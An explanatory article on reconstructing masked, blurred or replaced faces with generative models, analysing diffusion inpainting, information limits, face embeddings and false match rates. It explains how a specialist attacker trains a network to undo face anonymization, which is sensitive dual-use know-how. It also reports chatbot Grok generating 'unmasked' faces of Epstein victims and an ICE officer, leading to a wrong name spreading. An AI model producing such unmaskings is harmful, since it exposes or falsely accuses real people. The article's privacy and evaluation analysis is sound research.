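# Reconstructing masked faces with third-party generative models

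## What is a reconstruction attack on a masked face?

In a reconstruction attack, an attacker starts from a picture that hides someone's face and tries to produce a face that a human or a computer can match to that person. The picture might be a news photo with a crime victim's face blurred, a photo of a march in which protesters blurred one another before posting it, or a portrait that someone masked before sending it to an online retouching service.

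Reconstructing a masked face used to take some skill. Generative image models, which learn from huge collections of pictures to produce new ones, have made it easy to try, because they will fill almost any gap in a photograph with something that looks right. The result may have nothing to do with the missing face.

The attacker starts from a *masked input*, an image in which someone has hidden part or all of a face before a model or a viewer receives it. The term covers every method of hiding, so a photograph with a black box over the face counts as masked even if the person isn't wearing a mask.

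### The people involved and what the attacker wants

A typical case involves the person pictured, a holder of the masked input, and a *third-party model*, which is a generative model run by someone other than the person pictured. Users usually reach such a model through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They often have little choice. Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRIVATEEDIT* that many of the best image models are proprietary, and that even the freely available ones tend to need more memory than a phone has.

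The threat depends on who the holder is. In the setting Tamboli and colleagues study, the holder is the person pictured, who hides their own face before sending a portrait to an editing service, and the party to worry about is the company that runs the model. When a stranger finds a photograph of a masked person online and uploads it to a chatbot, the holder is the attacker and uses the model as a tool. A skilled attacker can also build a model at home, which is still a third-party model to the person pictured.

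An attacker may want to produce a good likeness of the hidden face or to identify the person. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, call the first goal face restoration and the second deanonymization, which means matching the face to one of a set of known people. They treat these as "two different levels of privacy violations". An attacker who has other photographs of the person may be able to do both. One who doesn't can still publish a good likeness and wait for a friend, relative or employer to recognise it, as the police do with a sketch.

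Identifying someone doesn't require reconstructing their face, either. In what they call "parrot recognition", researchers train a classifier on blurred faces until it identifies people directly from the blur. This is a privacy failure but not a reconstruction attack, which has to produce a face.

### Four ways of hiding a face

**A worn mask** is a physical covering, such as a medical mask, that a person is wearing when photographed. The attacker can still see the eyes, brows, forehead and hair, plus any shape the nose and jaw give the fabric. Cooper and Farid (2026), who tested how well commercial chatbots uncover half-hidden faces, note that a well-fitted mask may preserve some of the structure underneath, whereas deleting the lower half of a photograph leaves none. The camera never recorded the covered skin, so no processing of the file can recover it. A model can only fill in that area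 using the visible part of the photograph and the other faces in its training data.

**A solid fill** is a digital mask that replaces the face pixels with one constant value, usually black. The attacker still sees everything outside the fill, as well as the outline of the fill itself. Tamboli and colleagues write the operation as

I_m = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ c

Here I is the original image, M is a map with a 1 for every pixel to hide and a 0 for every other pixel, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and c is the constant. Wherever M is 1, the first term is zero and only c remains, so two photographs that differ only in the hidden pixels produce the same masked input.

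Fills vary in size. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tests a black bar over the eyes, Cooper and Farid cut away everything below the bridge of the nose, and Tamboli and colleagues cover the cheeks, nose, eyes and mouth but leave the hair, clothes and background. The black boxes over faces in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein are also fills. They are meant to protect victims' privacy, according to the German broadcaster DW, but the AI Incident Database (2026) records that users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the boxes.

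Blurring and pixelation degrade the face without deleting it, so the attacker can still see its colouring, its rough proportions and the position of the head. Gaussian blur, the most common kind, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the square of pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight. A larger square gives a stronger blur. In the heavy setting that Zhai and colleagues study, the square is 81 pixels on a side, so each blurred pixel mixes 6,561 original pixels. Pixelation lowers the resolution, so at 16 pixels on each axis the face becomes 256 coloured squares. Both methods discard detail, but their output still depends on the hidden face, unlike that of a solid fill.

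**Replacement by a synthetic face** puts a computer-generated face where the real one was. The attacker sees a convincing stranger with the original hair, clothes and surroundings, and often the original pose, expression or gaze. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether the software has access to the real face. DeepPrivacy, an older method, removes the face first and then generates a new one from the surroundings and five key points that mark the face's position. Methods that Rosberg and colleagues call "target-oriented" take the original face as input and alter it until recognition software no longer matches it to the original. They preserve expression and gaze much better, but they can carry over traces of the original identity that are too faint for a viewer to notice and that another model can learn to use.

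DeepPrivacy uses a model to fill a gap where a face should be, as does a person who asks a chatbot to unmask someone. DeepPrivacy relies on the new face being different from the original, whereas the person asking the chatbot hopes they match.

Some privacy tools fall outside all four categories. Fawkes, which Todt and colleagues also tested, makes tiny changes to a photograph that mislead recognition software but leave the person recognisable to friends. The face stays visible, so there is nothing to reconstruct.

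### How software compares two faces

Researchers need a way to check whether a recovered face belongs to the right person without relying on human judgment. Face recognition software compares faces by using a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called a *face embedding*. Comparing the photographs pixel by pixel doesn't work, because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel even when the person is the same. ArcFace, the network Cooper and Farid mainly rely on, produces 512 numbers for each face. Its training makes the lists for pictures of the same person more similar and the lists for different people less similar. No single number has a plain meaning, such as the width of the nose, and the lists are useful only when compared with one another.

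The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*. Think of each list as an arrow pointing somewhere in space. The score measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, and ignores how long they are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out the two lengths. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle and score 0, and (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and score −1. A higher score means the two lists are more alike. When Cooper and Farid scored pairs of different people, the results clustered close to 0 rather than −1, as one would expect of unrelated arrows.

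*FaceLinkGen*, a study of attacks on face-privacy tools, and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) both describe software that draws a recognisable face from only the numbers in an embedding. A stolen embedding can therefore do some of the same harm as a stolen photograph.

### Three attackers

Security researchers describe an attack by stating what the attacker has, can do and wants. The same black box over a face can protect it well against one attacker and poorly against another, so a claim that a masked face is "safe" means little unless it specifies the attacker.

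One possible attacker is the editing service itself, which receives customers' portraits as a normal part of its job and doesn't need to break into anything. Such an attacker is usually called *honest but curious*. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a server that checks users' identities. The server follows the agreed procedure but tries to recover the user's face from whatever it receives. Tamboli and colleagues make the same assumption about image editors. Their service has the whole transmitted image and the text of the request, and its operators know how the masking works. The operators don't have access to the original photograph or the software on the user's device, which in PRIVATEEDIT covers the face before upload and pastes it back afterwards. The label is a modelling assumption, and using it doesn't imply that any particular company behaves this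 way. It fits because customers can't check what a remote service stores, or whether it links their face from one session to the next.

A member of the public seems a much weaker attacker, with one photograph, a chatbot and no idea who the person is. Cooper and Farid place such attempts within "websleuthing", in which people investigate crimes online from public images. In January 2026, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), users of X had Grok "unmask" an immigration officer who had shot a woman in Minneapolis, and a wrong name soon spread with the invented face. Police forces and border agencies have recognition systems that compare the visible part of a masked face directly with a database of known people. Cooper and Farid stress that such a system does not help when the subject's identity is entirely unknown, and that people turn to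 chatbots in exactly those cases.

The specialist trains a model to reconstruct hidden faces. They take a large public collection of clear faces and hide them in the same way as the victim's, which gives thousands of pairs of hidden and clear faces. They then train the model to turn each hidden face into its clear original, and run it on the victim's picture. The victim need not appear in the collection. In the attack that Todt and colleagues define, the specialist can use the hiding method but doesn't know how it works. The researchers' example is a social media site that automatically anonymizes bystanders' faces, where the specialist uploads clear photographs and collects the altered versions to build a training set.

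Rosberg and colleagues train such a network against each replacement method they examine. The training penalizes every difference between the network's output and the original. One of the penalties is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings, so the training rewards recovering the person's identity as well as the image. A general-purpose image editor has not been trained this way on the hiding method in question.

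Guo and colleagues describe an attacker similar to the specialist, but one who doesn't generate an image of the face. This attacker scrapes photographs from the web, computes an embedding for each, and looks for the one with the highest cosine similarity to a protected face. A correct match links the protected face to the same person's other pictures, which often leads to a name. For their main test of this attack, they trained on only 2,048 images of 1,024 people, partly because some protection tools are slow to run and a real attacker would have to pay for every example.

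Evaluators have good reason to assume that the attacker is a specialist, although most people will never face one and the assumption is hard to justify for a holiday photograph. Todt and colleagues complain that researchers have often tested anonymization against an attacker who doesn't know that the picture has been altered, which is implausible when a face is visibly blurred. Guo and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An ordinary blurred photograph has no key, so if the method is public, the person is protected only by the loss of the information that the method destroyed.

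### A realistic picture is not a successful attack

Todt and colleagues measure a reconstruction attack by how well the attacker can identify people afterwards, and explicitly not by how good the restored image looks. Appearance can make an attack seem more or less successful than it is. They also require the attacker to identify people more successfully from the restored pictures than from the masked ones. Without that comparison, an attack could be credited with a match that the visible eyes and forehead would have given anyway.

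An attack can succeed without reproducing the original photograph. Guo and colleagues count a newly generated portrait as a success if it shows the same person, even though the pose and expression differ. The recovered face can even look rather unlike the original. When Rosberg and colleagues attacked several replacement methods, some of the recovered faces resembled the originals less closely than others did, but recognition software could still match them to the right person.

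A reconstruction can also fail in the opposite way, by being sharp, well lit and natural but showing someone who doesn't exist. This failure is harder to spot. Farid warned NPR that an enhanced picture may be clear and yet "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification", meaning that it can't establish who someone is. Generative models are very good at realism because their training rewards it, and a viewer who has never seen the hidden face can't check the result. Chatbot users who try to unmask a stranger are nearly always in that position. Researchers can test the same tools properly only because they start with a photograph of the whole face. They hide part of it themselves or find a second picture of the person wearing a mask, then compare the model's output with the original photograph.

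## How does a generative model fill in a face it cannot see?

In *generative inpainting*, a trained model fills a missing region of an image with content that is plausible given the visible part. Older software copied patches from elsewhere in the same picture, which works well for grass or sky. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generative Face Completion* that this fails on faces, because a photograph with the mouth hidden has no other mouth to copy. A model has to learn what mouths look like from other people's photographs. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 162,770 photographs from a public collection of celebrity faces.

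### Learning to remove noise

Most recent research on face inpainting uses *diffusion models*, which learn to produce images by learning to remove noise from them. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts by ruining photographs. A program adds a little random noise to every pixel, fades the picture slightly, and repeats this 1,000 times. The noise builds up in a predictable way, so one formula gives the state of the picture after any number of steps t:

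x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean photograph, ε is a set of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, ᾱ_t ends at about 0.00004, which gives the photograph a weight of about 0.006, so the picture is almost pure static.

For training, the program picks a photograph, a step and some noise at random, mixes them with the formula, and gives the mixture to a neural network, ε_θ. The network has to predict the noise. Its penalty is the squared error, averaged over many such examples:

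L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

A network can learn about faces by predicting noise, because subtracting the noise from a noisy photograph leaves the original. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in the predicted noise also minimises the error in the resulting estimate of the clean image, so the network is in effect predicting the finished picture at every step.

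To generate a new face, the program starts from an image of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the image, and the program removes a small share of it, adds a little fresh noise, and gives the result back to the network. After 1,000 rounds, the image is a face. Because the starting image and the added noise are random, each run produces a different face.

### Holding on to the visible part

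Nothing so far ties the new face to a particular masked input. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, found a way to do this with an ordinary face generator that had never been trained for inpainting. At each step their program takes the visible pixels of the masked input, adds as much noise as that step calls for, and writes them over the model's own version of the same region. With M again marking the hidden pixels, the rule is

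x_{t−1} = (1 − M) ⊙ x_known + M ⊙ x_model

The network processes the whole picture at once, so the noisy eyes and forehead affect what it generates below them. It does not use the pixels of a solid fill.

On its own, this works rather badly. Given a photograph of a dog with a piece missing, the model filled the gap with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of a dog. This happened because the program pastes in the known pixels without regard to what the model has generated next to them. Lugmayr and colleagues addressed this by adding noise back to the combined picture and denoising it again, so that the two parts could adjust to each other. The benefit levelled off after about ten repetitions.

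Other systems train the network for inpainting from the start, usually on a compressed version of the image. In this design, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced, an encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers called a *latent*, typically a quarter or an eighth as wide and as high. Diffusion runs on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. For inpainting, the network receives three things stacked together like sheets of paper. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2027), in *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

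z̃_t = z_t ‖ d(M) ‖ E((1 − M) ⊙ I)

The sign ‖ stands for the stacking, z_t is the noisy latent that the network has to clean up, d(M) is the mask shrunk to the size of the grid, and E(…) is the encoded visible part of the image I. The training loss has the same form as before:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z̃_t, y, t)‖² ]

The extra y is the text prompt. In training, the program hides part of a complete photograph and checks the network's prediction against the hidden part. Over many photographs, the network learns which lower faces tend to go with which upper faces. When someone later uses it on a real masked face, the gap starts as pure noise, and there is no hidden content to check the result against.

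*Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* (2025) describes the usual way to shrink a mask, which counts a grid cell as visible if most of the pixels under it are. According to *BrushNet* (2024), shrinking the mask is one reason why Blended Latent Diffusion, a widely used method, merges new and old content incorrectly.

The 2025 work on decoupled guidance encodes the complete original image and then discards the hidden cells. Because an encoder mixes information from neighbouring pixels, the remaining cells could hold traces of what lay under the mask. Such traces are harmless when the aim is a good-looking picture, but in a privacy test they would make the attacker seem more capable, since a real attacker receives an image whose hidden pixels were removed before any encoding.

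### What the makers of commercial editors disclose

People who ask a chatbot to unmask someone usually give it a picture and an instruction, without marking which pixels are hidden. Cooper and Farid did the same in their test. Developers can attach a mask that marks the area to edit, but OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes masking as "entirely prompt-based", meaning that the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. A reply in a developer forum thread, *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, warned that an older OpenAI model could "sometimes regenerate most of the image". RePaint writes the visible pixels back at every step, but an instruction-driven editor doesn't guarantee that they will be kept, so the eyes and forehead in its output may be new as well.

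Little is public about how these editors work internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which generates a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones) or a mixture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the next version's training data sources only in general terms: public internet material, data from partners, and data from users and trainers, filtered to reduce personal information.

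Google discloses little more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card refers readers to Gemini 3 Flash for its architecture, and the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers them to Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a large network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of input.

Outsiders therefore can't trace how one of these products generates a particular chin. This doesn't matter much for the question of identity, because the main argument below holds for any model that turns an input and some randomness into a picture.

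### One draw from the possible faces

Many lower faces could go with a given pair of eyes. An ideal inpainting model generates one of them at random, common ones more often than rare ones, so repeated runs can give different faces. Cooper and Farid found that repeated attempts on one photograph gave varying results. In 2017, Li and colleagues had already found that their model produced different eyes and eyebrows, all believable, when they changed the starting noise. The rest of the face limited the range, since a hidden eyebrow had to match the visible one.

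*VIPaint* (Agarwal, Hope and colleagues, 2024) notes that inpainting methods often fail to sample from the true range of possibilities, especially when the hidden region is large, such as half a face. The range a model produces also depends on whose photographs were in its training set. Lugmayr and colleagues warn that their model may reproduce that set's biases in gender, age and ethnicity.

A model trained only to minimise squared pixel error, by contrast, averages the possible faces. Suppose a pixel near the jaw is equally likely to be dark (40 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) or light (200), depending on how wide the jaw is. Guessing 40 gives an error of 0 half the time and 160 the other half, for an average squared error of 12,800. Guessing 120 is always wrong by 80, for a squared error of 6,400. The model therefore learns to output 120, although no possible face has that value there.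 Over thousands of pixels, this produces a smear. Li and colleagues got this result when they trained with squared error alone, and explained that the network learns "to smooth across various hypotheses".

A sampling model outputs either 40 or 200. Its picture is crisp, but its average squared error is 12,800, twice that of the blurry one. A random draw from a set of possibilities always has twice the expected squared error of their average, if the draw follows the true probabilities. The blurry picture is therefore the better pixel-by-pixel estimate of the hidden face.

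Diffusion models also train on squared error, but their output isn't blurry because they build the picture in many small, partly random steps. Early in a run, the network's estimate of the finished picture is a blurry average. The program moves only a small way towards it, adds fresh noise, and then makes a new estimate. The random changes build up, and after a while the half-formed picture leans towards, say, a narrow jaw. The next estimate averages over narrow-jawed faces only, so it is sharper. The run ends with one sharp face, in which chance has determined any details that the visible part left open.

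A completed face can look more realistic than another yet be less accurate. Lugmayr and colleagues hid half of each face and asked people which of two completions looked more realistic. LaMa, a model that gives a single fixed answer, won only 35.6% of the votes against their model, RePaint. Yet LaMa's completions were closer to the original photographs on LPIPS, a software measure of visible difference (0.138 against 0.165, where lower is closer). With everything hidden except a central square covering one-sixteenth of the image, LaMa's share fell to 24.7% while its lead in closeness grew (0.342 against 0.435). Rombach and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with photographs of places. Viewers preferred their diffusion model to LaMa by 68.1% to 31.9%, but LaMa's completions were slightly closer to the originals. The researchers attributed this to LaMa's single result being nearer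 to an average.

Lugmayr and colleagues argue that LPIPS is unsuitable for judging their model, because the model may rightly produce something different from the original. That is fair for image editing, but a reconstruction meant to identify a masked stranger fails if it differs from the original.

### A limit on what the output can reveal

Information theory has a theorem for this situation, the *data-processing inequality*. Write the process as a chain:

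person → masked input → output

The theorem states that

I(person; output) ≤ I(person; masked input)

The *mutual information* I(a; b) measures, in bits, how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. The inequality holds if the person affects the output only through the masked input. The model's weights and the prompt must therefore contain no information about this particular person, and the random noise must be independent of the person.

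Suppose photographs of two women, Anna and Berta, become identical once someone blacks out the lower half of each face. The model receives the same file either way, so it is exactly as likely to produce any given face for Anna as for Berta, and the result gives no reason to favour one woman over the other. A larger model or more computing time doesn't help, because the files are still the same. Cooper and Farid come to a similar view from the evidence. Since even purpose-built systems struggle to produce reliable identifications, they locate the difficulty "in the nature of the problem".

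The inequality sets only a ceiling. An editor that redraws the eyes may well deliver less information than the masked input contained.

An apparent counterexample is that recognition software sometimes does better on a completed face than on a masked one. Li and colleagues split some 20,000 photographs of about 1,000 people in half, hid parts of the faces in one half, and had the recogniser OpenFace look for the same people in the other. It found the right person more often when their model had filled the gap than when the gap held random noise, though still much less often than with the unmasked face.

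This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the best possible use of the masked input, because OpenFace uses that input imperfectly. Recognisers of this kind learn from whole faces, so a patch of noise or solid black distorts the embedding in ways unrelated to the person's identity. Filling the patch with a plausible mouth, even the wrong one, removes that distortion and lets the software make better use of the visible eyes.

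The last step in Li and colleagues' method, Poisson blending, only evens out the colour along the edge of the filled patch and can't add anything about the person. It still brought the completed faces closer to the originals by OpenFace's measure for all six masks they tried. With the lower half hidden, the distance fell from 0.576 to 0.541. The blurry model trained on squared error alone scored much worse, at 0.732. Some of that gap probably has the same cause, since blurred faces, like visible seams, are unlike the images a recogniser is trained on.

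A higher recognition score after completion is not evidence that the model recovered anything from behind the mask. It is fairer to compare that score with the score of a recogniser built for partly covered faces and run directly on the masked input.

### A million people and a thousand look-alikes

Suppose the hidden person is one of a million people, all equally likely. The visible eyes, brows and hair fit only a thousand of them. The model picks one of these thousand at random and draws that person's face, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the right person.

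Singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits of information. The eyes, brows and hair supplied about 10, and the other 10 are missing from the picture. Someone who names whoever the output resembles will therefore be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, however good the output looks. That is still a thousand times better than a blind guess, but the improvement comes entirely from the visible part of the face.

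The model may favor some faces over others. Suppose 100 of the thousand look-alikes resemble faces in its training set, and it draws one of those 90% of the time. Each of the 100 has a 0.9% chance of being drawn, and each of the other 900 about 0.011%. Since each of the thousand is equally likely to be the hidden person, the overall chance of a correct picture is 0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 0.011%, or 0.1%, the same as for an unbiased model. Bias changes who gets exposed or wrongly accused, but it doesn't make the method more accurate on average.

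Repeated draws raise the chance that the correct face appears at least once. If the model draws each of the 1,000 look-alikes with equal probability, that chance after k draws is 1 − 0.999^k, or about 9.5% after 100 draws, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. After 1,000 draws, the attacker has about 632 different faces but cannot tell which, if any, is correct, because the draws don't change how likely each look-alike is to be the hidden person. Continuing indefinitely would only reproduce the 1,000 faces that match the visible part, 999 of which belong to other people.

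Generating several reconstructions of the same masked face shows which features stay the same and which vary, and the ones that vary are guesses. A constant feature isn't necessarily right, because the model may be biased. Several reconstructions also help an attacker who can check them, perhaps by showing them to someone who knows the person. In that case the acquaintance supplies the missing information, and might have recognised the person from the eyes anyway.

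### Where identity can come from

Anything in the output that really does point to the hidden person must have come from one of four places.

- The visible pixels. How much they give away depends on what is showing. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, found that covering the eyes hid identity better than covering the nose, and that covering the mouth hid it least.
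- Regularities in the population. The look of the skin around the eyes says something about the age of the jaw, for example. Such patterns help a model get the general type right, but they can't separate Anna from Berta. Santos and colleagues note that standard diffusion models tend to drift towards an average face when nothing else identifies the person.
- Memory of the person from training. If the training data included many photographs of someone, the weights may carry information about that face, and the condition for the inequality fails. In the toy example, the model might draw a famous look-alike half the time, and be right far more often than 1 in 1,000 when the famous person is the one behind the mask. Cooper and Farid raise this possibility for the US senators in their test.
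- Reference images, meaning other photographs of the same person. Ding and colleagues give their model five for each face, while Santos and colleagues supply a face embedding computed from an unmasked picture. A prompt that names the person can play a similar part if the model has learned that person's face. Web search is another possible way in, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can draw on live search results while making an image.

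## How is it decided whether the recovered face is the same person?

Researchers usually run the recovered face and a real photograph of the person through a face recognition network and compute the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Any two faces get a score, so researchers must also choose a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A sensible threshold depends on how the network was trained to distinguish people, the scores it gives to pairs whose identities are known, and what the attacker wants to do with the face.

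### Training a network to separate people

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to identify the person in each photograph. The main version was trained on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. The program keeps an arrow described by 512 numbers for each person, called that person's centre. The network turns a photograph into another such arrow, called an embedding, and picks the person whose centre is at the smallest angle to it.

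Correct sorting isn't enough, because a network can achieve it while leaving many embeddings close to the border between two people. In use, it will mostly see people who weren't in the training set, so it needs tight clusters with wide gaps between them. Deng and colleagues produce the gaps with a handicap called a margin. Before working out the penalty for a photograph, the program adds 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to the angle between the photograph and its own person's centre:

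L = −log( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θ_j) ) )

Here θ_y is the angle to the correct centre, θ_j are the angles to the other centres, m is the margin, and s is a constant, set to 64, that sharpens the differences.

Suppose a photograph lies 50° from its own centre and 70° from the only other centre nearby. Without the margin, the network identifies the right person and the penalty is practically zero, so the network learns nothing more from the photograph. With the margin, the program treats 50° as 79°, so the wrong person seems closer and the penalty rises to about 9.3. The penalty falls close to zero only when the photograph is clearly more than 29° closer to its own centre than to the other.

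Deng and colleagues then discard the centres and keep the part of the network that produces embeddings, which also works on strangers.

They tested a smaller version of the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs of 5,749 people, none of whom were in the network's training data. A photograph's embedding lay on average 28° from the centre of the same person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre was about 67° away.

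Cooper and Farid checked their main results with a second network, AdaFace, which treats poor pictures differently. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) notes that some training photographs are so degraded that nobody could identify the person. A network trained to identify them anyway may learn shortcuts such as clothing colour. Kim, Jain and Liu found that the length of the embedding arrow tends to rise with picture quality, so they made the margin depend on that length. Training then gives more weight to hard cases among good pictures and little weight to those among bad ones.

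ArcFace and AdaFace perform almost equally well on easy photographs, with 99.83% and 99.82% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. When Kim and colleagues matched surveillance video to good portraits, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 65.26% of searches and ArcFace in 57.35%.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding vectors, so the score leaves out anything the length might indicate about poor image quality. The length probably wouldn't indicate much here anyway, because a generated chin is usually as sharp as a real one.

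### Turning a score into a decision

Patrick Grother works at NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, and a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it 0.562. The lower score was the strong match, because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people score that high with Paravision's algorithm. With NEC's algorithm, 1 in 500 pairs of different people score as high as the Lennon pictures did, and Grother counts that result as a failure. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair 6,803.72, which was also a strong match.

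A score therefore has to be compared with two sets of scores from the same network, one for pairs of photographs of the same person and one for pairs of different people. Choosing a threshold, the score at which two faces count as a match, means accepting two kinds of error. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the *non-match rate* is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the non-match rate. Grother describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets, since the consequences of each error depend on the use.

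Cooper and Farid calibrated ArcFace this way. For same-person pairs, they used two photographs of each of 100 people, taken in different places, light and poses. These pairs scored 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For different-person pairs, they paired faces of the same gender and race from a set of 400. These averaged 0.04, also with a standard deviation of 0.08. Matching on gender and race makes the test harder and fairer, because a random stranger is often easy to rule out.

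They then fitted a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, to the scores for different people. On a bell curve, the share of values above any point depends only on how many standard deviations that point lies above the average. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above it, and one in a million more than 4.75. The thresholds are therefore

1% false match rate: 0.04 + 2.33 × 0.08 ≈ 0.23

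one in a million: 0.04 + 4.75 × 0.08 = 0.42

Real photographs of the same person almost always score above even the second threshold. That threshold is about 3.6 standard deviations below their average of 0.71, and only about 1 value in 7,000 on a bell curve falls that low. Cooper and Farid report 0.0049%, or about 1 in 20,000, and rounding in the published averages could explain the difference. For AdaFace, which has its own thresholds, they report 0.0012%.

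The data can check the 1% threshold, but the one-in-a-million threshold is an extrapolation. If the 400 faces split evenly into eight groups by gender and race, they yield 9,800 matched pairs. About 98 of those would lie above the 1% threshold, which is enough to check it, but almost certainly none would lie above the one-in-a-million threshold. Rounding also affects the one-in-a-million threshold more. A standard deviation anywhere between 0.075 and 0.085 would be published as 0.08, and that range moves the threshold from about 0.40 to 0.44. The failure rate of 1 in 20,000 must also rest on a fitted curve, because 100 same-person pairs are too few to measure it by counting.

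Real populations also contain twins, siblings and look-alikes, whom Grother identifies as a source of very high scores between different people. A bell curve fitted to 400 unrelated people leaves them out, so the actual false match rate at 0.42 may be higher than one in a million.

The false match rate also varies between groups. Grother reports results for one commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Eastern Europe to about 1 in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa. Cooper and Farid also use a single threshold, an average for all eight groups, which may be too lenient for some faces and too strict for others.

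### One in a million, ten million times

A false match rate of one in a million sounds safe, and for a single comparison it is. Someone who searches a gallery of ten million faces makes ten million comparisons, however, and should expect about ten false matches:

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting no false matches is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, so a search for a person who isn't in the gallery will almost always return some wrong names. If the person is in the gallery and passes the threshold, their name will be one of about eleven.

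The thresholds below come from Cooper and Farid's average and standard deviation for different people. The last row goes beyond the rates they used.

| False match rate | Standard deviations above the average | ArcFace threshold | Expected false matches among ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.29 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.34 | 1,000 |
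| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.38 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

These counts assume that everyone in the gallery shares the hidden person's gender and race. A mixed gallery would produce fewer false matches, and one with many relatives would produce more.

To keep the chance of any false match in a search to 1%, the threshold has to rise to about 0.52. Two real photographs of the same person score 0.71 on average, so a search with a good photograph remains workable. A reconstruction that scores 0.45 against the right person would pass at the threshold for a one-in-a-million false match rate but fail at this one.

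Large tests of real systems lead to similarly strict settings. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched a gallery of 12 million mugshots for people who weren't in it. For only 1 in 400 of these searches to return a wrong face, an algorithm needed a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion per comparison. They add that this calculation is strictly valid only for software that compares the search photograph with every face in the gallery.

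An attacker could drop the threshold and take the highest-scoring face. On the same bell curve, the highest score among ten million strangers is typically about 0.46, so the right person has to score above that to come first. If a reconstruction scores 0.40 against the person it is meant to show, about 34 strangers would score higher.

### Verification, search and closed-set tests

Verification compares two faces, as a passport gate does. It suits an attacker who already suspects who the person is, or an editing service checking whether an upload shows a particular account holder. The false match rate applies directly because there is only one comparison.

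Comparing a suspect's photograph with the generated face is useful evidence only if the suspicion came from somewhere other than that face. When a generated face circulates on social media, each viewer compares it with everyone they know, so the person who gets named is the best match from a very large informal search. Comparing that person's photograph with the generated face afterwards adds little, because the resemblance is what raised the suspicion.

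A face search compares one face with a whole gallery and returns a ranked list of candidates. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person comes first. It doesn't cover searches for someone who isn't in the gallery, which can happen when a member of the public uploads a stranger's face to a search site such as PimEyes. A system that always returns its best few candidates will return a wrong person in every such search, so Grother puts its false alarm rate for these searches at 100%. Grother also mentions the arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police in Michigan and New Jersey wrongly identified through face recognition.

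A proper test of this kind of search needs two figures, which the UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) defines. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone above the threshold.

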